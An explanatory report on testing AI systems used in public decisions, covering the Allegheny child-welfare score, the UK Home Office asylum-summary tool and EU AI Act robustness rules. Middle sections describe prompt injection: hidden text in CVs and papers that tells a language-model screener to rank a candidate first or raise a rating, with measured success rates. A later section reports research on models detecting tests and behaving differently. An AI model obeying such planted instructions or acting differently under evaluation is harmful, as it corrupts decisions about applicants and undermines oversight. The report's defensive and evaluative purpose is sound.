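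Critics also object to the correct scores. An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that a family's use of county mental-health and similar services could add up to three points to a child's score, ABC17 News reports. That increase would raise a score of 15 to 18, where the high-risk protocol can begin. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group also criticised the lack of any way to amend past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups.

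A lawyer filed a disability discrimination complaint with the US Justice Department for one Allegheny family and filed or helped with complaints for two others, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reports that a county spokesman said officials knew of no such complaints. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an unsigned and strongly critical account, says the federal inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026. The county still says the tool is in use.

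## Language models that read applications and case files

Allegheny County's screeners could check a doubtful score against the raw records. Checking a summary is harder, because a reader can't see which facts are missing. In the UK, a large language model now writes summaries for officials who decide asylum claims. Such a model receives a prompt containing the office's instructions and the document to be read, then writes a reply.

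### The Home Office pilot

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a tool that summarises it. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 decision-makers used the tool in a first eight-week phase and 45 in a second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

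Specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups, so the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality. But the decision-makers saw only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the pilot couldn't show what happens when a faulty summary reaches someone who trusts it. The 23 minutes also exclude the specialists' time.

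Only 26 users replied to the survey after the first phase, and about six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Some users also complained that the summary didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. References would help a reader check the facts in a summary, but not find facts that it left out.

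The pilot relied on times that staff reported themselves, in two units that the Home Office chose because they were available. It had too few cases to compare outcomes fully across groups of claimants. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, adds that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities, languages or simple and complex cases. The evaluation reports no robustness test, such as checking whether the same account, worded differently, would produce the same summary.

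### After the rollout

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that all asylum caseworkers got the tool from April 2026, although on 28 April a minister still described it as "not yet fully operational" (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed the first review, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. A second review covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203.

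Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is uncertain. With 203 summaries, the margin of error on the 15% is about five points either way, so the bottom of the range is barely above 9%, even before allowing for chance in the pilot. The marking rules also seem to have changed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if specialists find it no use for getting oriented in the case or score it 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. More of the 203 might therefore have failed under the pilot's rules.

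Illingworth estimates that the department handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, so specialists checked roughly three in a thousand. If the tool summarised every case and the sample was typical, a 15% failure rate would mean more than 10,000 faulty summaries. Caseworkers reported seven problems through the inbox set up for this purpose. Illingworth reasonably treats that number as evidence about the inbox rather than the tool's accuracy, since people rarely use voluntary channels and can't report an omission they haven't noticed. Claimants could notice omissions, but they don't see the summaries.

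Ministers answer that decision-makers must read all the evidence, as Parallel Parliament records. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that it replaces that reading. The objection is serious but not conclusive, because pilot users described the summary as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a case may read the full transcript faster. The Home Office could test whether decision-makers still read the transcript by removing a key fact from some summaries of closed cases and counting how many of them notice the omission.

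The borders inspector is considering an investigation into the Home Office's AI asylum tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

### Measuring robustness in free text

On a loan application, a tester can limit a change in declared income to 5%. Text has no equally useful unit for measuring changes. Adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a second interpreter's translation of the same statement might change half the words and preserve the meaning. The set of allowed versions, $A(x)$ in the formula for adversarial accuracy, therefore has to consist of texts that a competent reader would treat as the same account. Random word replacement, the test AESIA proposed for police reports, doesn't produce such texts.

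Testers can write dates another way, add spelling mistakes, rearrange the attachments or have a second translator translate the interview again. A person should check each version, since a language model asked to reword a transcript may alter a fact. The test also needs changes that should affect the output, such as moving an arrest to a different year, to catch a tool whose output stays the same only because it ignores details.

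The output is text too, so testers can't just compare two numbers. One workable method is to list the facts a decision-maker needs from each transcript and count how many appear in the summary.

A language model may also give different answers to the same input, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a tester takes 200 transcripts whose summaries contained every key fact. When the tool summarizes the same transcripts again, 12 of the new summaries omit a key fact, compared with 20 when the transcripts are reworded first. About 12 of those 20 failures would probably have happened without the rewording, so rewording accounts for about eight, or 4% of transcripts.

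This random variation makes adversarial accuracy hard to interpret, because a single bad version is enough to fail a case. If each run has a 6% chance of losing a fact, and the tester tries five versions of each transcript, about 27% of transcripts will fail at least once even if the wording makes no difference. Testers can measure the failure rate due to random variation by also running the original transcript five times.

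### Instructions hidden in a document

Prompt injection means putting text into a document to steer the model that reads it. It can work because the model receives the office's instructions and the applicant's document together, and may follow a sentence in the document as if the office had written it. Applicants can hide the text from human readers but keep it readable by software. The asylum tool reads a transcript of an official interview, so it is less exposed than many other tools, such as those that read letters or CVs uploaded by people with something to gain.

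In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job over 100 rounds. They shuffled the CVs each round to keep their order from affecting the result. One CV contained an extra sentence that added no qualification but either praised the candidate or told the model to rank them first. The table shows how often that candidate rose in the ranking.

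| Candidates and model | Praise | Direct instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All equally experienced, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| All equally experienced, GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 59.7% |
| Less experienced candidate in a mixed pool, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.0% | 93.2% |
| Less experienced candidate in a mixed pool, GPT-4o-mini | 6.8% | 45.6% |

The praise column tests sensitivity to wording as much as resistance to attack, because many honest applicants praise themselves. An office that tested only GPT-4o-mini with praise would have reported a success rate of 7.4% and missed the 59.7% rate.

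Praise raised the GPT-4o-mini candidate by an average of 0.638 places across all rounds. If only 7.4% of attempts produced any rise, the successful ones must have moved the candidate up by at least 8.6 places on average, nearly from the bottom to the top of a list of ten. A successful attack, though rare, could therefore decide who got an interview.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is weaker on average when candidates differ in quality, but the less experienced candidates whom DeepSeek ranked under a direct instruction were an exception. They rose in 93.2% of attempts, by an average of 6.5 places, compared with 4.1 places when candidates were equally qualified. They had more room to climb because they started lower, but a rise of that size would usually put them above people with twice their experience.

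The benefit shrinks as more candidates add the sentence to their CVs. With DeepSeek and equally experienced candidates, the success rate approached zero once about 80% of the CVs contained it. A test with a single attacker therefore overstates what each candidate would gain if everyone added the sentence.

Few job applicants currently hide text in their CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions, only keywords such as skills the applicant may or may not have had. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, presumably to get past older keyword searches. A robustness test that tries only hidden instructions would miss what most of the flagged applicants did.

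Three general-purpose detectors also did badly on a test set of 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector caught five of the 100, another caught seven, and the third caught 87 but must have flagged more than 9,000 CVs to do so. Hidden keywords look like ordinary CV content once software has extracted them, so Zhang and colleagues instead looked for text that the software could read but a person couldn't see on the page.

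Their cheaper detector was correct in 86% of the cases it flagged. The false alarms included watermark fragments and decorative text. An employer or benefits office that rejected everyone the detector flagged would reject roughly one innocent person for every six who had hidden something. Removing the invisible text and assessing the rest would be safer.

### What the model would have done anyway

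Studies of AI-written peer reviews show why a test of an attack should include results without the attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used 1,000 reviews by various models and found that hidden instructions could raise acceptance rates to as high as 100%. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without any hidden instruction, so the attack could raise their acceptance rates by less than five percentage points.

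*Publish to Perish* (2025) found the same problem with hidden instructions that real authors had used. GPT-4o gave two of their papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without the instructions, so it was unclear whether the instructions had helped. The model also kept listing weaknesses, although the hidden text had told it not to.

In a larger test on 1,441 papers, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that a hidden instruction raised the average rating by only about 0.35, to 7.21. The effect was strongest when the instruction was at the beginning or end of the document. The small average increase can understate the effect on decisions, because a small rise is enough to get a borderline paper accepted.

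*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) handled the baseline better by measuring the attack only on papers that the model had rated below 8 without it. The study had 12 models review 898 papers with and without a hidden instruction. The attack raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to acceptance level, and its effect varied sharply between model families. The models' scores also varied without the attack. Llama-3.3-70B rated one conference's papers 2.43 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 rated papers at two other conferences slightly lower than the human reviewers did.

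For a benefits office, the equivalent comparison is how often the model approves the same claim without the hidden text. The office should also record how far each successful attack moved the result and whether it changed the decision.

### Twenty attempts at 3%

Some attackers can try more than once. If each attempt works with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

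$$
1-(1-p)^k
$$

With $p = 0.03$ and $k = 20$, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its model resists 97% of attacks even though someone with 20 tries would have a nearly even chance of success.

The 46% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If the model always responds to a given document in the same way, sending that document 20 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. The 3% would then mean that three documents in a hundred always work and the others never do. Variation between cases also lowers the figure. If half of all cases are immune and the other half have a 6% chance per attempt, the average is still 3%, but 20 attempts succeed in only about 35% of cases.

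An attacker who sees the result of each attempt and adjusts the next one can succeed much more than 46% of the time. A claimant who waits weeks for each decision learns slowly unless they can practise on a copy of the same model. An office can lower the risk by limiting resubmissions, or by having a person read the file after the second resubmission.

Many people making one attempt each create the same problem for the office. If 10,000 people apply in a month and 1% of them try an attack that works 3% of the time, the office should expect about three successes, with a 95% chance of at least one.

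The meaning of a published rate can also be unclear. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan, in which the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks" ranged from 94.3% for an Nvidia model to 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If 2.3% is the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, the model is very resistant. If it is the average for a single attack, at least one of 15 independent attacks would succeed about 29% of the time.

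Defences against prompt injection that their developers reported as strong have given way to adaptive testing, much as the image defences did.

### Results that expire

A robustness result applies to one model with one prompt. The supplier may update the model without changing the product's name, and the office can quickly rewrite its prompt. Either change can alter the model's answers on unchanged files. For example, asking for shorter summaries may unintentionally cause the model to leave out the dates of earlier arrests.

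Published accounts disagree on which model the Home Office uses. Open Rights Group says GPT-4o, while Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, says the 2023 model GPT-4. Illingworth notes that no published government document names the model. The department has also refused to publish the prompts. It says the summary tool doesn't learn or change through use, a claim Open Rights Group calls unverified. Even if the claim is true, the supplier or the department's own staff could still change the tool.

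According to Illingworth, the department says it has no independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a better reason to test them often than to go without an audit. The higher failure rate since the pilot could come from a new model, a new prompt, harder cases or different marking, and the published figures can't separate these causes.

An office can check whether an update has made the model worse by running a set of closed cases through the old and new versions. If it used different cases for each version, it would need about 460 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 9% to 15%. Using the same cases for both usually takes fewer. The office should keep some of the cases away from whoever writes the prompt, or staff may adjust the prompt until those particular cases pass.

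Poor test results also go out of date. The CV study used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and suppliers have since released far more capable models. Gray Swan's results suggest that some of these are much harder to manipulate. But offices that still use older models don't get that protection, and if Open Rights Group is right about GPT-4o, the Home Office is one of them.

### Models that suspect a test

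Some advanced models can suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of its Mythos 5.2 model, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice it made. The audits were part of an alignment assessment, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Based on its tests of models before deployment, the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Neither finding has yet been shown to matter for routine office tasks such as summarising a transcript.

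It is less clear how a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. One critic, cheema, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did measure an effect, by comparing how six models acting as agents handled warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, whereas the usual fear is that a model will behave well only while somebody is watching.

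Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The objective that a model inferred for the test seemed to matter most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that they were supposed to resist prompt injection. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the real cases came from a programming tool.

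In an office, a model that checks for hidden instructions might make a similar mistake and ignore a genuine note in a file, such as a request not to contact the claimant's family. Invented case files may make this more likely, since Infobae reports that stronger models more easily detect synthetic data and inconsistencies.

An office can check whether a model handles test files differently from live ones by having the same specialists grade its summaries of test files and of randomly chosen live files, without telling them which are which. The office doesn't need to know whether the model can recognize a test. If the failure rates differ by more than chance and case difficulty can explain, results on the test files are a poor guide to live use.

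## The EU AI Act and government testing rules

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require a company that wants to sell a new benefits or credit-scoring model in the EU to have a file with evidence that the model is accurate, robust and secure. The 2024 law sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including public benefits, credit scoring, hiring, policing and asylum.

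Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops or commissions a system and then sells it or starts using it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so a ministry that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

Some Annex III systems are exempt from the requirements because they pose no significant risk, for example if they only do preparatory work for a human decision. The exemption doesn't cover models that profile people, such as one that ranks claimants by their risk of fraud. The provider of a tool that only summarises case files might argue that it qualifies. The provider makes this judgement itself, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires it to document its reasons before release, and national authorities can ask to see them.

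### From a test result to a CE mark

Suppose a supplier wants to sell the claims model from the invented example, which got 85% of 1,000 test claims right without an attack and 59.5% under attack. Both percentages appear in several documents before a benefits office can use the model.

The supplier starts with risk management under Article 9, listing what could go wrong and then testing the model before release against metrics and thresholds it chose in advance to suit the model's purpose. The law doesn't set the thresholds, so the same model could pass if the supplier requires at least 55% of claims to stay right under attack and fail if it requires 65%. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that Article 9 also allows some residual risk. The supplier therefore has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable,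 which is much easier than showing that nothing can go wrong.

AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish guide with the word-change test for police reports, describes testing as a cycle. The provider sets objectives and metrics, plans and runs experiments, interprets the results and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider repeats the cycle, perhaps with added metrics or redesigned experiments, until it reaches its goal. This is a sensible way to develop a model, but it produces poor evidence because a provider that keeps revising the test and running it on the same claims will probably pass in the end, even if the model has barely improved. The provider can prevent this by setting aside some claims for a single final test and writing down the pass mark beforehand.

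The guide's list of robustness metrics is also less useful than it looks, because it consists of ordinary performance measures such as Cohen's kappa, the F1 score and the confusion matrix. These measure robustness only if the provider calculates them on both the original records and altered ones. Otherwise, the robustness chapter of the file may not contain a robustness test.

A provider may supplement historical test data by testing an Annex III system in real-world conditions before release, alone or with the office that plans to use it, subject to safeguards. This would allow the kind of silent trial that could have caught most of the problems in Amsterdam.

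The results then go into the technical documentation, along with the test logs and signed reports. This file must show that the system meets the requirements and allow authorities to check that it does. Nolte and colleagues note that it must give accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. AESIA recommends adding the lowest acceptable value for each robustness metric and updating the file after every retraining. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

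Checking accuracy by group often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that an office would rather not hold. The amended Act lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, if other data isn't enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Deployers may now do the same under similar conditions, but they don't have to. A city in Amsterdam's position could therefore run its own checks instead of relying on the developer's.

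The benefits office receives some of the results in the instructions for use, which claimants don't receive. Article 15 requires the instructions to declare the model's accuracy and the metrics behind it. Article 13 adds the levels of robustness and security that the provider tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. Neither article prescribes a metric for robustness, so for the same test the supplier could report either 59.5% or that 70% of the right answers held.

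The next step is the conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the requirements. For a benefits model, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts a CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database.

After release, the provider must monitor the system under a plan included in the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on this plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. AESIA recommends giving deployers dashboards for monitoring the robustness metrics and a channel for reporting problems to the provider.

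Accuracy is hard to monitor when nobody knows yet which answers were right. AESIA suggests estimating it from the model's confidence. If the model's confidence is 90% on each of 100 claims, the estimate is 90 right answers. This can work when the mix of claimants changes, provided the model's confidence was well calibrated. But if a rule change makes a second address harmless, the model's confidence will stay the same, so the estimate will still be 90 even if only 70 answers are now right. An office therefore still needs to check a random sample of outcomes.

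A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the system keeps learning in use and the provider described the changes in advance in the original file.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change the system's behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Technical measures against these attacks must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model fail.

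Adversarial accuracy is therefore mainly evidence of cybersecurity under the Act. Nolte and colleagues match the legal term "robustness" with natural robustness, such as resistance to noise and distribution shift. A file that reports only an attack test would omit most of what paragraph 4 requires. If the benefits office's claimant types 1,200 instead of 2,100 by accident, the error falls under paragraph 4, but a deliberate false entry seems to fall under paragraph 5.

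Even that is debatable, because "unauthorised third party" is an awkward description of a claimant who is entitled to fill in the form. The phrase fits the Colombian poverty scores even less well, because officials with access to the records helped to falsify them. But the mention of adversarial examples supports a broader reading, and paragraph 4 also mentions problems that arise from a system's interaction with people. A provider would be wise to test for false entries whichever paragraph covers them.

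Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" makes the duty on accidental faults stricter than the duty on attacks, for which the Act requires only resilience. They suggest this is because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. The distinction may suit a factory robot better than a benefits office, where fraud can cost more than honest mistakes, as it does in Britain.

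Neither duty is unlimited, because the provider may take account of the system's purpose, the state of the art and the other requirements it has to meet. The state of the art can change quickly. On the loan data, an attack from 2024 exposed weaknesses that one from 2021 had missed. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring the provider to review the appropriate level of robustness regularly, so the provider should re-examine old results.

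The Act also lets the provider choose the accuracy metric, and a convenient choice can hide a weakness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a model catches 120 of them and correctly clears 720 of the 800 sound ones. An attack then makes the model miss 60 of the 120 it had caught. Overall accuracy falls only from 84% to 78%, while the share of wrong claims caught falls from 60% to 30%.

| Metric | Before the attack | Under attack |
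|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, all claims | 84% | 78% |
| Share of wrong claims caught | 60% | 30% |

The provider could truthfully declare a loss of six points, even though the attack halved the number of wrong claims the model catches. Nolte and colleagues compare this to "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever fairness metric makes their model look best. They want standards to explain how a provider should choose a metric.

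The Act's requirement of "consistent" performance is also unclear. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric varies over time, but the Act sets no limit on that variation. If an office checks 1,000 random claims a month and the model is right on 85% of claims overall, chance alone can move the monthly figure by about two points either way. A model that is right on 60% of claims every month is also more consistent than one that varies between 80% and 90%, even though it is always less accurate.

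A provider can meet part of paragraph 4 with redundancy, such as backups and plans for a safe shutdown. AESIA's example is a police system that runs in several data centres, so that a failure in one doesn't interrupt the service. This keeps the system available, but every copy of the model will give the same wrong answer to the same report. In AESIA's other example, which is more relevant to the quality of decisions, an employee promotion system lists staff with less information than average so that someone can correct the data. It also produces a second ranking using estimates of the missing values. A similar check in Allegheny County might have revealed that the data feed was returning zeros.

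Nolte and colleagues insist that the Act's duty applies to the whole system, which may include databases, user interfaces and the software that prepares the inputs, as well as the model that researchers usually test. They argue that a provider should assess each component and then combine the results. Allegheny's fault also shows why, because it occurred in queries that an attack on the scoring formula alone would not have tested.

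Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Suppose a benefits office checks only the claims that its model flags, then retrains the model on what it finds. If the model seldom flags couples, the office finds few errors in their claims, and the next version may flag them even less. The paragraph is aimed at systems that learn continuously, but AESIA advises treating periodic retraining the same way. Nolte and colleagues add that a model nobody retrains can also change the population it scores, which could bring it under the general accuracy duty.

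### Who checks the file

The provider alone assesses a benefits or credit-scoring model, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page with the law's text and a summary. Annex III lists eight groups of uses, and providers must use this procedure, called "internal control", for groups 2 to 8. Only for biometrics, the first group, may the assessment involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

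Internal control has three steps, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. No one outside the provider has to rerun the attack on the 850 claims or read about it before the model goes into use.

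The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven groups. The Commission must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the law assigns its procedures and identifies regulatory blind spots.

The rules differ for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For example, if a hospital's diagnostic model counts as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure for devices, which can involve an outside body. This applies even if the model also falls under Annex III.

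After a system is released, national market surveillance authorities can demand its technical file. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the file through these authorities. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they use. Exceptions include systems that police, border authorities and some financial institutions provide themselves.

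A public office can also become a provider without meaning to. If a ministry turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening claims, it takes on the provider's duties for the high-risk system. The amended Act requires the original supplier to share documentation and known failure modes, and to provide technical access for testing, unless the supplier clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the ministry would have to produce evidence about the model with no right to the supplier's help under that rule, so it should ask for test access before it signs the contract.

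### What "certified" can mean

When a seller calls a model certified, the buyer needs to ask who certified what.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness, in research | Whoever ran the proof | No change within a stated set alters the model's answer |
| CE mark on a benefits or credit model | The provider | The provider assessed its own system and declared that it complies |
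| Notified body's certificate | An independent assessor | An outsider examined the quality system and the technical documentation |
| Private licence or seal | Its author or owner | Whatever its terms cover, which may not include accuracy under attack |

AESIA adds to the confusion in its guide, which says a provider can certify a model's robustness before and after release and points to the Hippocratic License, the RAIL licences and a seal from the Ethicas foundation. The two kinds of licence restrict what people may do with a model, which may prevent some harmful uses but doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. This lapse is strange because the guide explains formal proofs competently elsewhere.

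The amended Act also treats a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. This applies only to the extent that the product's declaration under that law covers those requirements. Article 15 classes adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue, so a buyer should check that the declaration covers misleading inputs as well as passwords, updates and network access.

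### The new dates and the exemption for older systems

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| New Annex III system, such as benefits or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
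| New high-risk AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| Other older high-risk system, such as a bank's credit model | Only after a significant design change |

A system is "older" if the first unit of its type and model was on the market or in use before the relevant starting date. According to the regulation's explanatory text, later copies also count, as long as the design stays the same. A supplier could therefore sell its first copy of a credit model in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to other banks without ever preparing the file.

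How long this lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Banks regularly refit their credit models to new data, which can alter many scores without obviously changing the design. Robustness can also change a great deal, as when adversarial training made TabTransformer much harder to mislead without altering its architecture. If refitting never counts as a design change, an old model could become much easier to mislead without triggering the Act's requirements.

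### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the Official Journal, providers that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", meaning they are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding law. The Commission explained this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

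Without a standard, our supplier has to argue that 59.5% is an appropriate level of accuracy under attack, and an authority may disagree. If a cited standard prescribed the attack, the allowed changes and the pass mark, the supplier could show that it had followed the standard, and an authority would need a reason to question the result. Following a standard is voluntary, so a provider can still make its case another way.

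The European Commission said in its request for the standards that each one gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first published standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. A quality management system sets out how a company designs, tests and corrects its products, so a provider can follow EN 18286 fully and still have a model that fails on most claims under attack.

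Standards for the test results themselves are further behind. In December 2025, AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard for both accuracy and robustness. In August 2026, DIN, the German standards body, opened separate projects for the two subjects, as Parts 4 and 5 of the series. Cybersecurity has its own draft, prEN 18282. EN 18286 was the first standard to appear, so none of these had been published by the end of July 2026.

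If accuracy and robustness end up in separate standards, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity for one before the other. A buyer who sees "complies with harmonised standards" in an offer should ask which standards.

The new projects opened about 16 months before the requirements take effect. The earlier delay gives reason to doubt that they will finish in time. The standards were due in April 2025, but in November of that year Tamponi and colleagues reported that they would be ready in early 2026. If the robustness standard is late again, providers will have to base their case on the Act's text, the Commission's guidelines and any research they find persuasive.

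### Who writes the standards

A committee that chooses the attack and pass mark for a robustness test can in practice decide whether a model is lawful, so its membership matters. The AI committee, JTC 21, belongs to the private organisations CEN and CENELEC. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

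The group had already asked the Commission for some of this. The Commission replied that it didn't receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers and that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It also said it can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't meet the legal requirements, but has no power to interfere in the technical content of one that does.

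The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, and accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps. The complaint still identifies a real problem for robustness tests. If a standard allowed attacks of only ten steps, as in some of the image tests that later researchers overturned, an outsider would want to know whether the committee chose ten for a technical reason or because members' products fail at a hundred. The committee's minutes might help answer that. Even the finished standards are hard to consult because copyright restricts access to them, as Tamponi and colleagues note.

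### Is the law too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues complain that Article 15 sets goals without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. They fear that providers will interpret such general duties arbitrarily and comply only superficially. Nolte and colleagues find several of the same gaps, including undefined terms and the lack of a method for measuring consistency.

The usual defence is that no single threshold could suit every use. AESIA takes this view, calling robustness inseparable from the system's domain and purpose. The argument is strong, because a model that keeps 70% of its right answers might be adequate for choosing which claims to check, if staff also check a random sample, but alarming for controlling an insulin pump.

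Tamponi and colleagues accept most of this, and they don't want a universal pass mark either. They object to standards meant to cover every sector at once. The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary, but it also expects the general ones to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission, in its original request, allowed for specifications by domain and asked for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing between them.

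They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, supplemented by standards for each domain. Each domain would have a list of the changes its systems are likely to face, matched with suitable tests. For benefits, the list might include mistyped amounts, undeclared income, a failed data feed and an influx of new claimants. Because standards take years to revise and attacks improve faster, a shared repository would hold current methods, and providers could propose new ones.

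The domain lists would be a clear improvement, since much of the existing work on robustness standards covers only neural networks and many offices use other kinds of model. The repository is riskier because providers have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. Published defences against image attacks failed repeatedly when outsiders chose the attack, so the repository would need contributions from people who are trying to break the models.

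A standard could also require full reporting without setting a pass mark. Every provider would state which fields it altered and by how much, which attack it ran and for how long, how many cases it counted, and the accuracy before and after the attack. This would work for loans, benefits and medical scans. An authority could compare two credit models without first working out what each percentage means.

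### Australia, Britain and the United States

Australia's technical standard for government AI is more specific about the tests. It says agencies must run failure and stress tests but only "should" run adversarial ones. A failure test that cuts off one source of data could have exposed the fault in Allegheny County. But an agency could meet all the mandatory parts and still not know how easily applicants could game a score, as some did in Colombia. Recommending adversarial tests rather than requiring them might be reasonable for a model whose inputs all come from official records, but not for one that relies on what people declare about themselves.

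The UK relies on guidance, including a cross-government framework for testing AI, and the Home Office could publish its asylum evaluation without a robustness test.

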